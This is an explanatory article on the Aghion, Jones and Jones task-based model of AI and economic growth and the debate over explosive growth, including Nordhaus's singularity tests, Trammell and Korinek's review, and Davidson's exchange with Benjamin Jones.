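# The Aghion, Jones and Jones model of AI and growth in debates over explosive growth

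## The model and its conditions for explosive growth

The Aghion, Jones and Jones model is a model of how economic growth changes as machines take over more of the work that people do. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for some 150 years. Economists and forecasters disagree over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could push growth far above that rate, or even make it accelerate without limit, and much of their argument relies on this model or a related one.

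Philippe Aghion of the Collège de France, Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University and Charles Jones of Stanford University presented the model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), which became a book chapter in 2019. They examined whether growth might accelerate into a "singularity", a question William Nordhaus had surveyed two years earlier. They treat AI as the latest stage of automation that began at least 200 years ago with the spinning jenny and the steam engine, so they can check the model against history. The twentieth century had a great deal of automation but a fairly stable growth rate, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation that automation speeds up growth.

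### Tasks and weak links

In a task-based model, all output comes from a large number of jobs, which economists call tasks. A restaurant dinner, for example, requires cooking, carrying food to the table and washing plates. People do each task until someone automates it, and then capital (machines, buildings and software) does it, as when a dishwasher washes the plates.

How much the dishwasher helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If the price of one task falls by 1 percent relative to the others, buyers raise the relative quantity they buy by σ percent. Tasks are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, as in the restaurant, where no number of clean plates makes up for a missing cook. When σ = 1, a case called Cobb-Douglas, each task keeps a fixed share of total spending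 whatever its price.

If dishwashers became almost free, the restaurant would not wash a thousand times more plates, so washing would shrink to a trivial part of its costs and nearly all the money would go to the cook and the waiter. The economist William Baumol described this effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, in 1967. Sectors that improve fast become cheap and shrink as a share of spending, so growth comes to depend on the slow ones. An essential task that is hard to automate or improve is called a bottleneck, or weak link. In the chapter's words, growth depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

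The chapter's main case has σ below 1. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) interpret the evidence as showing that the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital as a whole is currently no more than one. This supports the main case, but the evidence concerns present machines, and sufficiently capable AI might change the elasticity.

### Steady growth with almost everything automated

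The chapter starts from a simpler model that the economist Joseph Zeira published in 1998, with σ = 1. There output is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labor, A is the level of technology and α is the share of tasks that machines do. α is also the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital. If technology improves at rate g, output per person grows at g/(1 − α) in the long run, because better technology pays for more machines, which raise output again. With g at 1.33 percent, an α of one-third gives growth of 2 percent, and an α of two-thirds gives 4 percent. So growth and the capital share should both have climbed as automation spread. Over most of the twentieth century neither did.

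Aghion and colleagues repair this by setting σ below 1. Write m for the share of tasks that people still do. Output then becomes

Y = A F(BK, CL), with B = (1/(1 − m))^(1/(1−σ)) and C = (1/m)^(1/(1−σ))

where F is a standard production function with elasticity σ. As m falls, B falls and C rises. Automation spreads a given stock of machines over more tasks and gathers a given workforce onto fewer, so it works like an improvement in labor, which the authors themselves call surprising.

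Suppose automation takes over a constant fraction θ of the remaining tasks each year. Then m shrinks toward zero without reaching it, and C grows at the steady rate θ/(1 − σ). If σ were 1/2, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year would give growth of 2 percent a year indefinitely. Although the number of workers stays fixed, the number per remaining task grows exponentially.

The chapter's simulation follows such an economy for 500 years, starting with no automation and with C growing by 2 percent a year. Machines end up doing almost every task, yet growth settles at a steady rate, the capital share levels off near one-third and labor keeps about two-thirds of income. Labor's share stays high because automated output is so cheap that most spending goes to the few tasks people still do. Each newly automated task raises the capital share, while the growing abundance of machines lowers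 it by making automated output cheaper. In the limit these effects balance, and the capital share equals (K/Y)^((σ−1)/σ), which is one-third when capital is worth three years of output and σ = 1/2.

The result depends on two assumptions. First, θ must not be too high relative to the rate of investment, or the capital share goes to 100 percent. Second, automation must be the only kind of technical progress, which Aghion, Jones and Jones concede "seems too extreme", since people also build better machines for tasks that machines already do. In a second simulation, they let general technology A improve by 2 percent a year and pace automation so that the capital share stays constant for 150 years. Growth then rises at an increasing rate. The first simulation therefore shows that near-total automation can coexist with ordinary growth, but it is a poor basis for predicting that it will.

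### Automating the search for ideas

So far technology has improved by itself or stood still. In the second half of the model it comes from research, which is also a bundle of tasks that machines can take over. To keep things simple, people and ideas alone now make the goods (Y = AL), and new ideas arrive at the rate

Ȧ = A^φ F(BK, CS)

where A is the stock of ideas, Ȧ is the yearly addition to it and S is the number of researchers. B and C work as before, for research tasks.

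The parameter φ (phi) governs how past ideas affect the discovery of new ones. Jones (2021) explains in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that past discoveries make researchers more productive when φ is above 0 and make new ideas harder to find when it is below 0. A constant research effort produces constant percentage growth in ideas only when φ = 1. When φ is below 1, each further percent takes more research than the last, so steady growth requires research effort to keep growing.

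If AI takes over one batch of research tasks and automation then stops, researchers concentrate on the remaining tasks. With σ below 1, they are still the scarce input, but there are now more of them on each task, so ideas come faster for a while. In the usual case, where φ is below 1, the larger stock of ideas then makes further percentage gains harder, and growth falls back to its old rate, though the economy stays permanently richer. The single step raises growth permanently only if φ = 1.

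Continuing automation is different. If a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks goes to machines every year, long-run growth in ideas is

(growth of C + growth of S) / (1 − φ)

Without automation, only the second term remains, and growth ultimately depends on population, which supplies the researchers. The first term can sustain growth in place of the second. If the number of researchers is constant, φ = 1/2, and C grows by 1 percent a year, the stock of ideas grows by 2 percent a year forever.

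This formula holds only if capital grows faster than C and S combined. With a constant research force, that requires φ to be above 0. If φ is lower, machines become the scarce input in research and growth dwindles.

When σ is above 1, machines can replace researchers entirely, and under fairly general conditions capital accumulation makes growth explode, even without new automation. Aghion and colleagues cite the absence of such an explosion so far as one reason to treat σ below 1 as the natural case.

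### Four routes to an explosion

The chapter distinguishes two events that writers on the singularity tend to conflate. In a Type I growth explosion, growth rates rise without limit but are finite at every date. In a Type II growth explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. In an earlier version of their review, Trammell and Korinek (2020) point out that basic physics rules out a Type II explosion, and that the useful question is whether growth could resemble one for some time before land, energy or some other limit stops it.

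Full automation of goods production gives a Type I explosion. Production no longer needs labor, so output is Y = AK, where A is the level of technology and K is capital. Output grows at g + sA − δ, where g is the rate at which technology improves, s is the share of output that people invest and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Suppose g is 2 percent a year, s is 20 percent and δ is 5 percent. When a machine yields half its own value in output each year (A = 0.5), the economy grows by 7 percent a year. About 35 years later, A has doubled and growth is 17 percent. The explosion requires technology to keep improving, because if A were constant, growth would be steady, though perhaps fast.

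Full automation of research can have a more extreme effect. Ideas then follow Ȧ = K A^φ, and because ideas raise output and output is invested in machines, this behaves much like Ȧ = A^(1+φ). If φ is above 0, the stock of ideas in the second equation becomes infinite at the date 1/(φA₀^φ), where A₀ is the starting stock, which is a Type II explosion. With φ at 1/2, for example, each doubling of the stock takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If φ is below 0, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and there is no explosion even though machines do all the research.

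Both cases suppose that machines do everything in at least one sector. The third example does without that, at a price: σ must equal 1. Let α be the automated share of goods tasks and β the automated share of research tasks, and let η (eta) be the power to which the stock of ideas raises output:

Y = A^η K^α L^(1−α) and Ȧ = K^β S^λ A^φ

S is constant here, so its exponent λ, which allows for duplicated effort among researchers, has no bearing on the outcome. With φ below 1, a Type II explosion occurs if

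ηβ > (1 − α)(1 − φ)

The last step of the proof in the book is wrong, as Charles Jones notes on a corrected copy of the chapter, but the condition itself is still correct.

Ideas and capital form a feedback loop. A 1 percent increase in the stock of ideas eventually raises capital by η/(1 − α) percent, and a 1 percent increase in capital eventually raises the stock of ideas by β/(1 − φ) percent. If the product of these two numbers is above 1, each round of the loop produces a larger percentage increase than the one that started it.

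If η = 1 and automation advances equally in both sectors, so that α = β, the condition becomes α > (1 − φ)/(2 − φ), and the threshold depends only on φ. At φ = 1/2, an explosion requires machines to do more than one-third of all tasks. The evidence points to a much lower φ, and so a higher threshold. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared American productivity growth with research effort from 1930 to 2015 and found that the output of a given amount of research halves about every 13 years. Their aggregate figure implies a φ of about −2.4, and Jones, using the same line of evidence, puts it at roughly −2. At φ = −2, machines would have to do more than three-quarters of all tasks.

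Research automation alone does not get there. With φ = −2, η = 1 and no automation of goods production, a fully automated research sector gives 1 on the left side of the condition and 3 on the right. Goods production would have to be more than two-thirds automated as well. (The estimates do vary by field. For the density of transistors on computer chips, the figures of Bloom and colleagues imply a φ of about 0.8.)

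These thresholds apply only when σ = 1. In that case, a task that resists automation never takes a larger share of spending, however cheap the other tasks become, so it never becomes a tighter bottleneck. When σ is below 1, the bottleneck does tighten, and no degree of partial automation produces an explosion. If σ were only slightly below 1, growth might rise for a long time before scarce labor limited it, but the feedback loop would eventually fail.

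The fourth example starts with superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, rather than with automation. It divides tasks into cognitive and physical ones and assumes that an AI can improve its own cognitive productivity, A, according to Ȧ = A^(1+ω). If ω is above 0, the AI's intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. The direct effect on output may still be modest, because physical tasks are also essential to production. Output explodes only if the AI can also find ways to raise productivity in physical tasks without limit. The chapter's equations are equally compatible with that assumption and with a fixed ceiling on physical productivity.

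### The chapter's own objections

Aghion and colleagues do not predict explosive growth, and they give four reasons why it might never happen. One is that some essential tasks may be impossible to automate. More automation could still raise growth in that case, but the economy could not run without labor, and if σ is below 1, growth could not explode.

Ideas may also run out. The authors distinguish two explanations for a low φ. One is the burden of knowledge, in which researchers must learn more and more before they can add anything new. An AI that can absorb far more than a person might avoid this problem. The other is fishing out, in which people find the easy ideas first. A better researcher still faces the same depleted stock of ideas, and the authors write that AI "wouldn't change what is in the pond". Fishing out could also slow an AI's attempts to improve itself.

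Physical law could limit growth even if machines did every task with superhuman intelligence. Computing speed has risen by a factor of about 100 billion since the Second World War, while thermodynamics limits how much more efficient power plants can become. When σ is below 1, growth depends more on the power plants than on the computers. Suppose σ is 1/2 and an AI makes half of all tasks infinitely productive. Output doubles, then doubles again when the freed workers and machines move to the other half, and then stops rising. Jones (2026) makes the same point in a later essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, using desktop computers, which have 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s. Their users are nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

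The last objection is about incentives and draws on creative destruction, in which a new product takes the market from an older one. Aghion and Peter Howitt modeled this in 1992, work that earned Aghion a quarter of the 2025 economics prize, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Philippe Aghion* (2025). In the chapter's appendix, each innovation takes two steps. AI can speed up the first, which needs no human research, but the second needs human researchers. As the first step gets faster, the next innovation comes sooner, so whoever pays for the second step has less time to profit before a rival replaces the product. In the extreme case, the expected profit falls to zero, nobody funds the human step, and growth stops.

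The authors admit that this outcome is fragile. If AI can also perform the second step, explosive growth becomes possible again. And if speeding up the first step costs money, firms will stop paying for it once the human step no longer follows, so AI would not become fast enough to stop growth.

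## Nordhaus's singularity test and Trammell and Korinek's review

The chapter gives conditions for an explosion but no way to tell from economic statistics whether one is approaching. William Nordhaus of Yale University had already proposed tests for this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a working paper circulated in 2015, two years before the chapter, which cites it. Nordhaus revised the paper in January 2017, and the journal version, Nordhaus (2021), came out two years after the book. The tests belong to Nordhaus's own model, which predates the chapter's and reaches an explosion by a different route.

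### Computers as a substitute for everything else

In the revised paper, Nordhaus (2017) has two inputs produce all output. One is information capital, such as computers and software. The other is labor, which also stands in for every other scarce input. Output is

Y = F(AK, L)

where K is information capital, A is its productivity and L is labor. Here σ measures how easily information capital replaces labor, whereas in the chapter it measures how easily one task makes up for another. Technology improves only by raising A, at a constant rate that the model takes as given.

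Output growth is a weighted average of the growth of effective information capital, AK, and the growth of labor. The weight on capital is the capital share, so long-run growth depends on how that share changes. If σ is below 1, computers become a trivial share of costs as they get cheaper, and output per person eventually stops growing. If σ = 1, the capital share is fixed and growth settles at a constant rate. If σ is above 1, firms buy so much more computing as its price falls that the capital share climbs toward 100 percent. Output then becomes proportional to AK, and growth rises without limit as A increases.

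Nordhaus's model produces the same Type I growth explosion that Aghion, Jones and Jones obtain by automating all goods production. Tasks are complements in their model, and the explosion comes from automating the last human task. Nordhaus's model doesn't need that step, because computers substitute well for labor from the start and gradually crowd it out.

Nordhaus simulated the process with constant labor, σ at 1.25 and A rising by 10 percent a year. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. It takes this long because σ is not far above 1. At 1.25, the ratio of capital's income to labor's rises only with the fifth root of effective capital per worker, so moving from a capital share of 30 percent to one of 80 percent takes roughly a 70,000-fold increase in effective capital per worker. Wages also explode, growing by 200 percent a year in year 80, because total income grows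 much faster than labor's share of it shrinks.

Nordhaus also considered whether consumers could produce the same effect by shifting their spending toward information goods. Such a shift could raise growth to the rate of the information sector, but no further. American data on 89 categories of consumption since 1929 suggest that spending has instead shifted slightly away from the categories whose prices fell fastest, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. This is a mild case of Baumol's cost disease, and it supports the chapter's choice of σ below 1. Information goods may be an exception, since their share of spending rose as their prices fell, but Nordhaus found no consistent pattern across the six information categories.

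### The six tests

The number of tests depends on the version. The economist Robin Hanson, in his blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, counts six predictions in the 2015 paper and treats the estimates of σ separately. In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus announced five tests, now including σ, and added a sixth. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a web page that applies some of the tests to current data, attributes essentially the same six to the 2021 article. The results below are from the 2017 revision, in which Nordhaus defined a singularity as economic growth above 20 percent a year.

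| Test | Evidence for the United States | Result | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labor is above 1 | Estimates are close to 1 | Ambiguous | None |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0 percent a year in 2000–2014 | Failed | None |
| The capital share is rising | It rose by almost 0.5 percentage points a year after 2000 | Passed | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
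| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio has drifted down since 1960 | Failed | None |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | It has risen since 1960, with especially strong growth in intellectual property | Passed | More than 100 years away |
| Productivity is surging outside information technology, a sign of gains that official statistics miss | No broad surge through 2014 | Failed | None |

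Nordhaus concluded that "the Singularity is not near". The test that matters most to the model was the least informative, since on σ "the data speak softly if at all". The projected dates are also rough, because Nordhaus extended the recent trend in the capital share in a straight line to 80 percent, its level in the simulated economy when growth passes 20 percent. Nordhaus called such projections primitive and warned that housing and measurement errors might explain much of the rise in the capital share.

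In the 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek report that updating Nordhaus's analysis to 2025 does not change the conclusions. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Trammell worked on a tracker of 12 indicators, saw "no decisive evidence of transformation" as of July 2026. It rated six indicators as neutral, including output growth and both measures of productivity growth. Four gave mild evidence, among them electricity generation and real interest rates, which an earlier edition of the tracker had rated neutral. Two gave strong evidence: the capital share, and software and research as a share of business capital.

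The lab decides whether evidence is "strong" by comparing each indicator with the range that its behavior before 2020 would predict if its trend had gone flat in 2010. An old upward trend that continues can therefore count as strong evidence, and both of the strong indicators are of this kind.

The lab kept three of Nordhaus's six tests. It dropped two because the data are hard to obtain or interpret, and a third, the ratio of capital to output, because it is unclear which way the ratio should move. The ratio might rise at first, if machines multiply before they raise output much, but it should fall once growth depends on capital, because each machine should then produce more and more. The failure of this test in Nordhaus's analysis is therefore weak evidence against an explosion.

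One hint of a change in productivity comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab. In an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Where's The Evidence That AI Increases Productivity?*, he estimated early in 2026 that American productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade. A single year is too short to establish a trend, and the lab's July update found no break in labor productivity.

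### What a failed test leaves open

Nordhaus tests for a gradual shift of income toward capital, which happens when σ is above 1. One can infer from the chapter's equations that an economy with σ below 1 could come close to full automation without such a shift.

If σ is 1/2 and capital is worth three years of output, as in the chapter's illustration, the capital share equals one-third of the square of the automated share of tasks. It is 27 percent when machines do 90 percent of tasks and 33 percent when they do 99 percent. If people invest 20 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, growth is below 2 percent in both cases. If machines then take over the last 1 percent of tasks, the capital share rises to 100 percent, output becomes proportional to capital, and growth jumps to 15 percent a year.

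An economist applying Nordhaus's tests the year before would have found steady productivity growth and a capital share that had barely moved. The failed tests are therefore evidence against the slow takeover in Nordhaus's model, but they are little evidence of how many tasks remain. There would be some warning if machines took over the last tasks over a decade or two, because automation would outpace investment and the capital share would rise, though far faster than a linear projection from past data would predict. Nordhaus recognized how much the last worker matters, noting that cutting an airplane's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while cutting it from one to none raises it infinitely.

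Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They imagine a robot that can do any job but costs too much to be worth building. Ordinary growth keeps raising wages while the robot's cost stays the same, so at some point firms start to build robots, even though the robot has not improved. From then on, capital and labor are perfect substitutes at the margin. Trammell and Korinek infer that rapid growth will probably arrive eventually, whether or not current data suggest that it is imminent. They add that if automated research sets off the change, it could come with very little warning in economic statistics. But data that show no sign of an explosion are just as compatible with one never happening, so these arguments weaken the tests without adding evidence that an explosion will occur.

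### One framework for both models

Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford University when he revised the review, and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia put the two models into one equation:

Y = F(AK, BL)

A is now the productivity of capital and B the productivity of labor. Nordhaus assumes a high σ between capital and labor and a rising A, whereas in the chapter's model σ is low and automation raises B while lowering A. The models therefore describe different stages. The chapter explains how an economy can automate for centuries while labor remains the scarce input, and Nordhaus's model shows what happens once capital can replace labor in general. An economy moves from the first stage to the second when machines can do every task, or when automation outpaces investment for so long that machines are no longer more plentiful on their tasks than people are on theirs.

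After that point, growth depends on how fast machines can build more machines. Trammell and Korinek find that this raises growth under almost any standard assumptions, and they see natural resources as the main obstacle. Suppose land and other fixed resources receive 5 percent of income, more than they do now, and that this share stays constant. Full automation then raises the capital share from about a third to 95 percent. If technology improves by 1.33 percent a year, long-run growth rises from 2 percent to almost 27 percent a year. Growth then stays at that rate unless research is automated too, whereas without the resource limit it would keep accelerating. If resources are harder to replace than this example assumes, they will eventually hold growth down, but their share of income is not rising appreciably now.

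Automating research alone has a much less certain effect. Goods production still needs people, so output rises only in proportion to technology and the workforce. Machines do the research, and their number grows with output. Growth explodes if λ is greater than 1 − φ, where λ measures how much a larger research effort speeds up discovery. When doubling the effort doubles the speed, λ is 1, and this becomes the chapter's condition that φ is greater than 0.

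Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that λ is only about one-third of 1 − φ. In that case, growth would still fade with a constant population, even if research were automated. With a growing population, automating research would raise long-run growth in output per person from one-third of the population growth rate to one-half, which is not explosive. A temporary surge is still possible. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months.

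The one-third figure might also be wrong for machines. It comes from human research across the whole economy, and for semiconductors alone the ratio is about 5, well above the threshold of 1. Average researcher quality may have fallen as the profession grew, which would not happen with copies of the best AI system. Allowing for this raises the economy-wide ratio to about three-fifths. On the other side, research might depend on experiments that have to run one after another, or on information that only real production generates. Either would limit how much extra computing could achieve. (Korinek later took up the research feedback loop with Tom Davidson in a separate model.)

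The review's conclusions became more definite over successive versions. The 2020 version was subtitled "A guide to the vast range of possibilities" and listed them. By 2023, Trammell and Korinek wrote that the literature suggested sufficiently advanced AI would probably let capital both replicate and improve itself, and so speed up growth. The September 2025 revision separates the two effects. In their current abstract, Trammell and Korinek write that fully automating production "robustly" raises growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the transformation but might not produce it alone. The *Annual Review of Economics* published the review in 2026.

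The word "robustly" describes what follows full automation, not how likely full automation is. Trammell and Korinek decline to assign probabilities to their scenarios.

### The 2023 evaluations

Trammell had also reviewed the chapter by Aghion and colleagues for The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research. He rated it 92 out of 100 and called it the best economics paper so far on its subject. Seth Benzell, another economist who studies automation, also reviewed it for The Unjournal and rated it 80.

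Trammell mainly complained that Aghion, Jones and Jones underplayed their most dramatic result. Their third example gives a condition for a Type II explosion when machines do only part of the work. If machines do all goods production, α is 1, the right side of the condition becomes zero, and any automation of research satisfies it. An AI that could do every job in both sectors would therefore always produce a Type II explosion, however quickly ideas became harder to find. Trammell wrote that this "could have been the paper's headline result", but the paper never quite states it. While working on the evaluation, Trammell also found the error in the proof of the third example and several smaller mistakes.

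"Always" here means for every value of φ, not in every possible economy. The chapter's equations leave out natural resources, and in their later review Trammell and Korinek show that if resources are essential and hard to replace, growth can eventually slow even with both sectors automated. Trammell's point still changes how the chapter's pages on low φ read. They make falling research productivity look like a general barrier to explosive growth, but it is a barrier only as long as goods production needs people.

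Trammell also noted that the capital share in the chapter's model rises toward its ceiling even though σ is below 1. A rising capital share, one of the two Nordhaus tests that the American economy passed, therefore does not prove that capital and labor have become substitutes. Benzell questioned the same evidence because the recorded increase may consist of profits from market power rather than payments for the use of capital.

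Benzell mainly objected that the chapter assumes people save a fixed share of output. In models Benzell had built with colleagues, young people save out of their wages and retired people spend what they own. Automation moves income from the young to the old, so saving falls. In some cases, the lost investment outweighs the productivity gain and leaves later generations poorer. This cannot happen in the chapter, where better technology always leads to more machines.

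Trammell and Korinek offer a partial answer in the 2025 revision. When machines can build machines, the return on saving rises with the machines' productivity. An investor with conventional preferences would then postpone so much consumption that saving could not fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating. But that calculation is for a single long-lived investor, while Benzell is concerned with people who have limited lifespans and can save only from their wages. Both works leave open who owns the machines and how far ahead those owners plan.

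Aghion and colleagues replied in February 2023 that the evaluators "make many excellent points, and we agree with them all". They explained that the chapter's wide scope came from a conference on the economics of AI, and they posted a corrected proof on their websites. They do not plan a further revision, so the saving rate in the published model is still fixed.

### New goods and measured output

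All these works treat output as a single quantity that either explodes or does not. Trammell came to doubt that gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, would show an explosion. Trammell's argument in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025) starts from how statisticians calculate real GDP growth. They average the growth rates of all goods, weighting each by its share of spending at the time. A good that becomes extremely plentiful can also become so cheap that its growth hardly affects the average.

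Suppose full automation makes the output of every existing good grow by 50 percent a year and also makes possible a new good whose output grows by only 3 percent a year. If people already have nearly all they want of the old goods, they may devote 98 percent of their spending to the new one. Measured growth is then about 4 percent. This is Baumol's cost disease without a human bottleneck, since machines make everything. The slow-growing good did not exist before automation, so nobody could have found it by searching today's economy for tasks that are hard to automate.

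Standard models agree that full automation speeds up GDP growth because they leave out such goods. Trammell does not consider this omission a strong reason to expect slow growth. He thinks sufficiently advanced AI would much more likely than not push world growth above the roughly 10 percent a year that several East Asian economies sustained while catching up with richer countries, and he considers far higher rates plausible. But he doubts confident forecasts that measured growth will keep accelerating.

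Charles Jones, who co-wrote the chapter, has since worked with Trammell on a better measure. In the slides for *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) note that Nathan Rothschild was enormously rich when he died of an infection in 1836. More of the goods that existed then could not have saved him, and a cure would have been worth far more than its price suggests. They propose to infer living standards from the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying.

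## Tom Davidson's reports and Benjamin Jones's objections

Trammell and Korinek would not say how likely their scenarios are, but Tom Davidson did in a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), asked whether gross world product, the combined output of all countries, might grow by more than 30 percent a year by 2100, about ten times the present rate. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated an 80 percent chance of AI that would bring growth of 20 to 30 percent a year by 2100, and Davidson wanted to know whether economics gave good reason to dismiss that estimate.

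### Workers that output can buy

Davidson calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Machines have always been accumulable, because people invest part of what they produce. For most of history labor was too, because extra food supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Labor stopped being accumulable in the richer countries around 1880, when families there began having fewer children even as their incomes rose. Growth in the leading economies then stopped accelerating.

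The loop speeds up growth because any number of factories can use the same idea. Doubling workers and machines doubles output with existing technology, and doubling technology as well more than doubles it. When output can buy more of all three, growth accelerates unless new ideas very quickly become harder to find. An AI that could do any human job would let output buy more workers again, since an economy could then build workers as it builds machines.

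The historical half of this argument is weaker. Davidson concedes that the ancient data are very uncertain and that most papers on long-run growth describe a single jump around the Industrial Revolution. His best evidence for the loop comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that were cut off from one another 10,000 years ago. By 1500, their levels of technology ranked in the same order as their original populations. Chance would produce that order one time in 120, but the regions differed in many ways besides population.

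The argument about AI does not depend on the history, because standard models of modern growth also tend to predict explosive growth once capital can replace labor. Here Davidson relies partly on the chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones. He takes from it the result that automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, and he uses its account of bottlenecks to explain why a century of automation has not sped up growth.

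The main objection comes from the same model, in which a single essential task that machines cannot do would prevent an explosion. Davidson answers that people might eventually automate every task or reorganize work to avoid those that machines cannot do. Some jobs, such as those of priests or carers, may stay human because customers want a human. In the chapter's model, such jobs would eventually take up nearly all spending. Davidson doubts this, because governments and firms competing for resources and military power would not let their spending on automated goods fall toward zero. If automated tasks instead keep a constant share of spending, the economy behaves as if σ were 1, and partial automation can be enough for explosive growth.

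Growth could also accelerate without complete automation if machines kept improving and took over a rising share of the remaining tasks each year, such as half in the first year, two-thirds in the second and three-quarters in the third. Growth could even surge for a time before a permanent bottleneck began to limit it. This last possibility is the most relevant to Davidson's question, because his definition of explosive growth sets no minimum duration. The answer then depends on how large the surge is, and he and Benjamin Jones came to disagree about that.

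Davidson's preferred reply to the objection that ideas are getting harder to find is that automating tasks is itself a kind of research. Machines that did all research could therefore automate goods production too, and growth would then accelerate whatever the value of φ. He also cites an estimate that φ is 0.85 for machine-learning software, far higher than for the whole economy.

In a plain-language summary of his *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) gave at least a 10 percent probability to AI driving explosive growth this century. He multiplied a chance of more than 30 percent that human-level AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one-third that explosive growth follows. The full report is inconsistent on this probability, as its outline of the appendices gives about 30 percent. Davidson also gave at least a 25 percent chance to a slowdown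 in which the world economy doubles only about every 50 years. Nordhaus's tests lowered Davidson's probability of explosive growth before 2040 but had little effect on his view of the second half of the century.

These judgments date from 2021, and the estimates of when AI would arrive are the most outdated. The one-third estimate depends instead on bottlenecks. Davidson thought it less likely than not that a bottleneck would keep growth below 30 percent, but said he had spent very little time on the question.

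### The exchange with Benjamin Jones

Open Philanthropy collected reviews of the report, including one by Benjamin Jones, a co-author of the chapter. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, Jones praised the report's balance and clarity but considered 30 percent growth "very unlikely", though he declined to give a number. He and Davidson exchanged two rounds of replies.

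Davidson and Jones first disagreed about whether explosive growth had a historical precedent. Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent a year, so a further tenfold rise to 30 percent would not be wholly new. Jones accepted that growth had accelerated but objected to measuring the change as a ratio. If ancient growth was 0.03 percent, the increase was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the increase was infinite. He argued that history reliably shows that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points.

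Davidson granted that the ratio is sensitive and said he would rely on it less. He imagined economists in 1600, who had seen growth rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent. By Jones's reasoning, they would have expected growth to rise by at most another 0.3 points, and they would have been wrong. He also suggested counting only growth rates that lasted through several doublings of output, which rules out arbitrarily low starting points. The example is a reason not to dismiss 30 percent growth, but it gives little evidence of how probable such growth is, because Davidson picked a date shortly before a jump he knew had happened.

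Jones then argued that with 30 percent growth, income per person would double about every two and a half years and be roughly 1,000 times higher after 25 years. (Compounding at exactly 30 percent gives about 700.) American income today is about 100 times what a person needs to survive, so those 25 years would have to bring ten times all the material progress in history. Davidson replied that for thousands of years technical progress mostly supported more people instead of richer ones, so income per person understates that progress. He preferred to say that such growth would fit the last century's progress into ten years. In his summary he gives the example of electrification, which took Britain and the United States about 70 years and would have taken seven at that pace.

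Davidson also proposed a way for output to grow many times over without exotic inventions. Average output was about $10,000 per person, while some people consumed more than $1 million a year. Raising everyone to that level over 18 years would take 30 percent annual growth. Jones objected that this describes catch-up growth, whereas growth models of AI concern the most advanced economies. Poor countries often fail to use technology that already exists, and Jones saw no explanation of how AI would fix corruption, conflict or weak property rights. Davidson answered that skilled workers who move to poor countries still earn high salaries, which suggests that a shortage of skills is part of the problem.

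Catch-up growth counts toward Davidson's 30 percent because his definition concerns world output. But it cannot account for most of a hundredfold increase, because people in rich countries also have incomes far below $1 million a year. His claim that the growth would need little new infrastructure is hard to accept for a standard of living that includes large houses and frequent flights.

Jones conceded the point about population but questioned how long such growth could last. A century of 30 percent annual growth would multiply income by 250 billion, which he considered practically the same as a singularity. If Davidson meant a limited period, "like a decade, then things seem more plausible", Jones said. Davidson agreed that the claim becomes less plausible over longer periods, but added that growth might last longer if output included what AIs and robots consume.

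### Old airplanes, new colliders

Growth that fast would also make existing equipment obsolete within a few years. The change from horses to airplanes eliminated most stables and required airports, supply chains and new skills. Jones expected an even larger replacement to be slow and to meet resistance. Airlines and pilots would try to block whatever made them worthless, and governments already struggle to deal with worker displacement at ordinary rates of growth.

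Davidson answered that AI could do a lot without new infrastructure. If it matched the best human experts, it could supply medical advice, legal work, teaching and software in any quantity and guide factory workers through their tasks. Where the law required a licensed human, the AI could do the work and the human could approve it. Jones replied that doctors and lawyers would resist too, that public-sector unions would protect government jobs, and that a human who still performs an essential step remains a bottleneck.

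Davidson accepted that politics could significantly delay explosive growth but doubted that it could prevent it permanently. If a single region let AI and robots automate its economy, others would have to copy it or it would come to dominate world output. This is a good reply to the claim that resistance would stop explosive growth permanently, but it gives less support for expecting such growth by 2100. It also assumes that the permissive region can obtain the chips, energy and materials it needs.

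Jones's objection about travel is more basic. In the chapter, once machines can do every task, adding machines raises output in proportion. Jones now doubted this. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but more of them would not get anyone across town faster, and could worsen the traffic. Large gains would require inventing a new way to travel, so invention is the bottleneck. Invention is also limited, because researchers must test their theories against evidence. An AI that needed a bigger particle collider to decide between two theories would have to wait for people or robots to build it.

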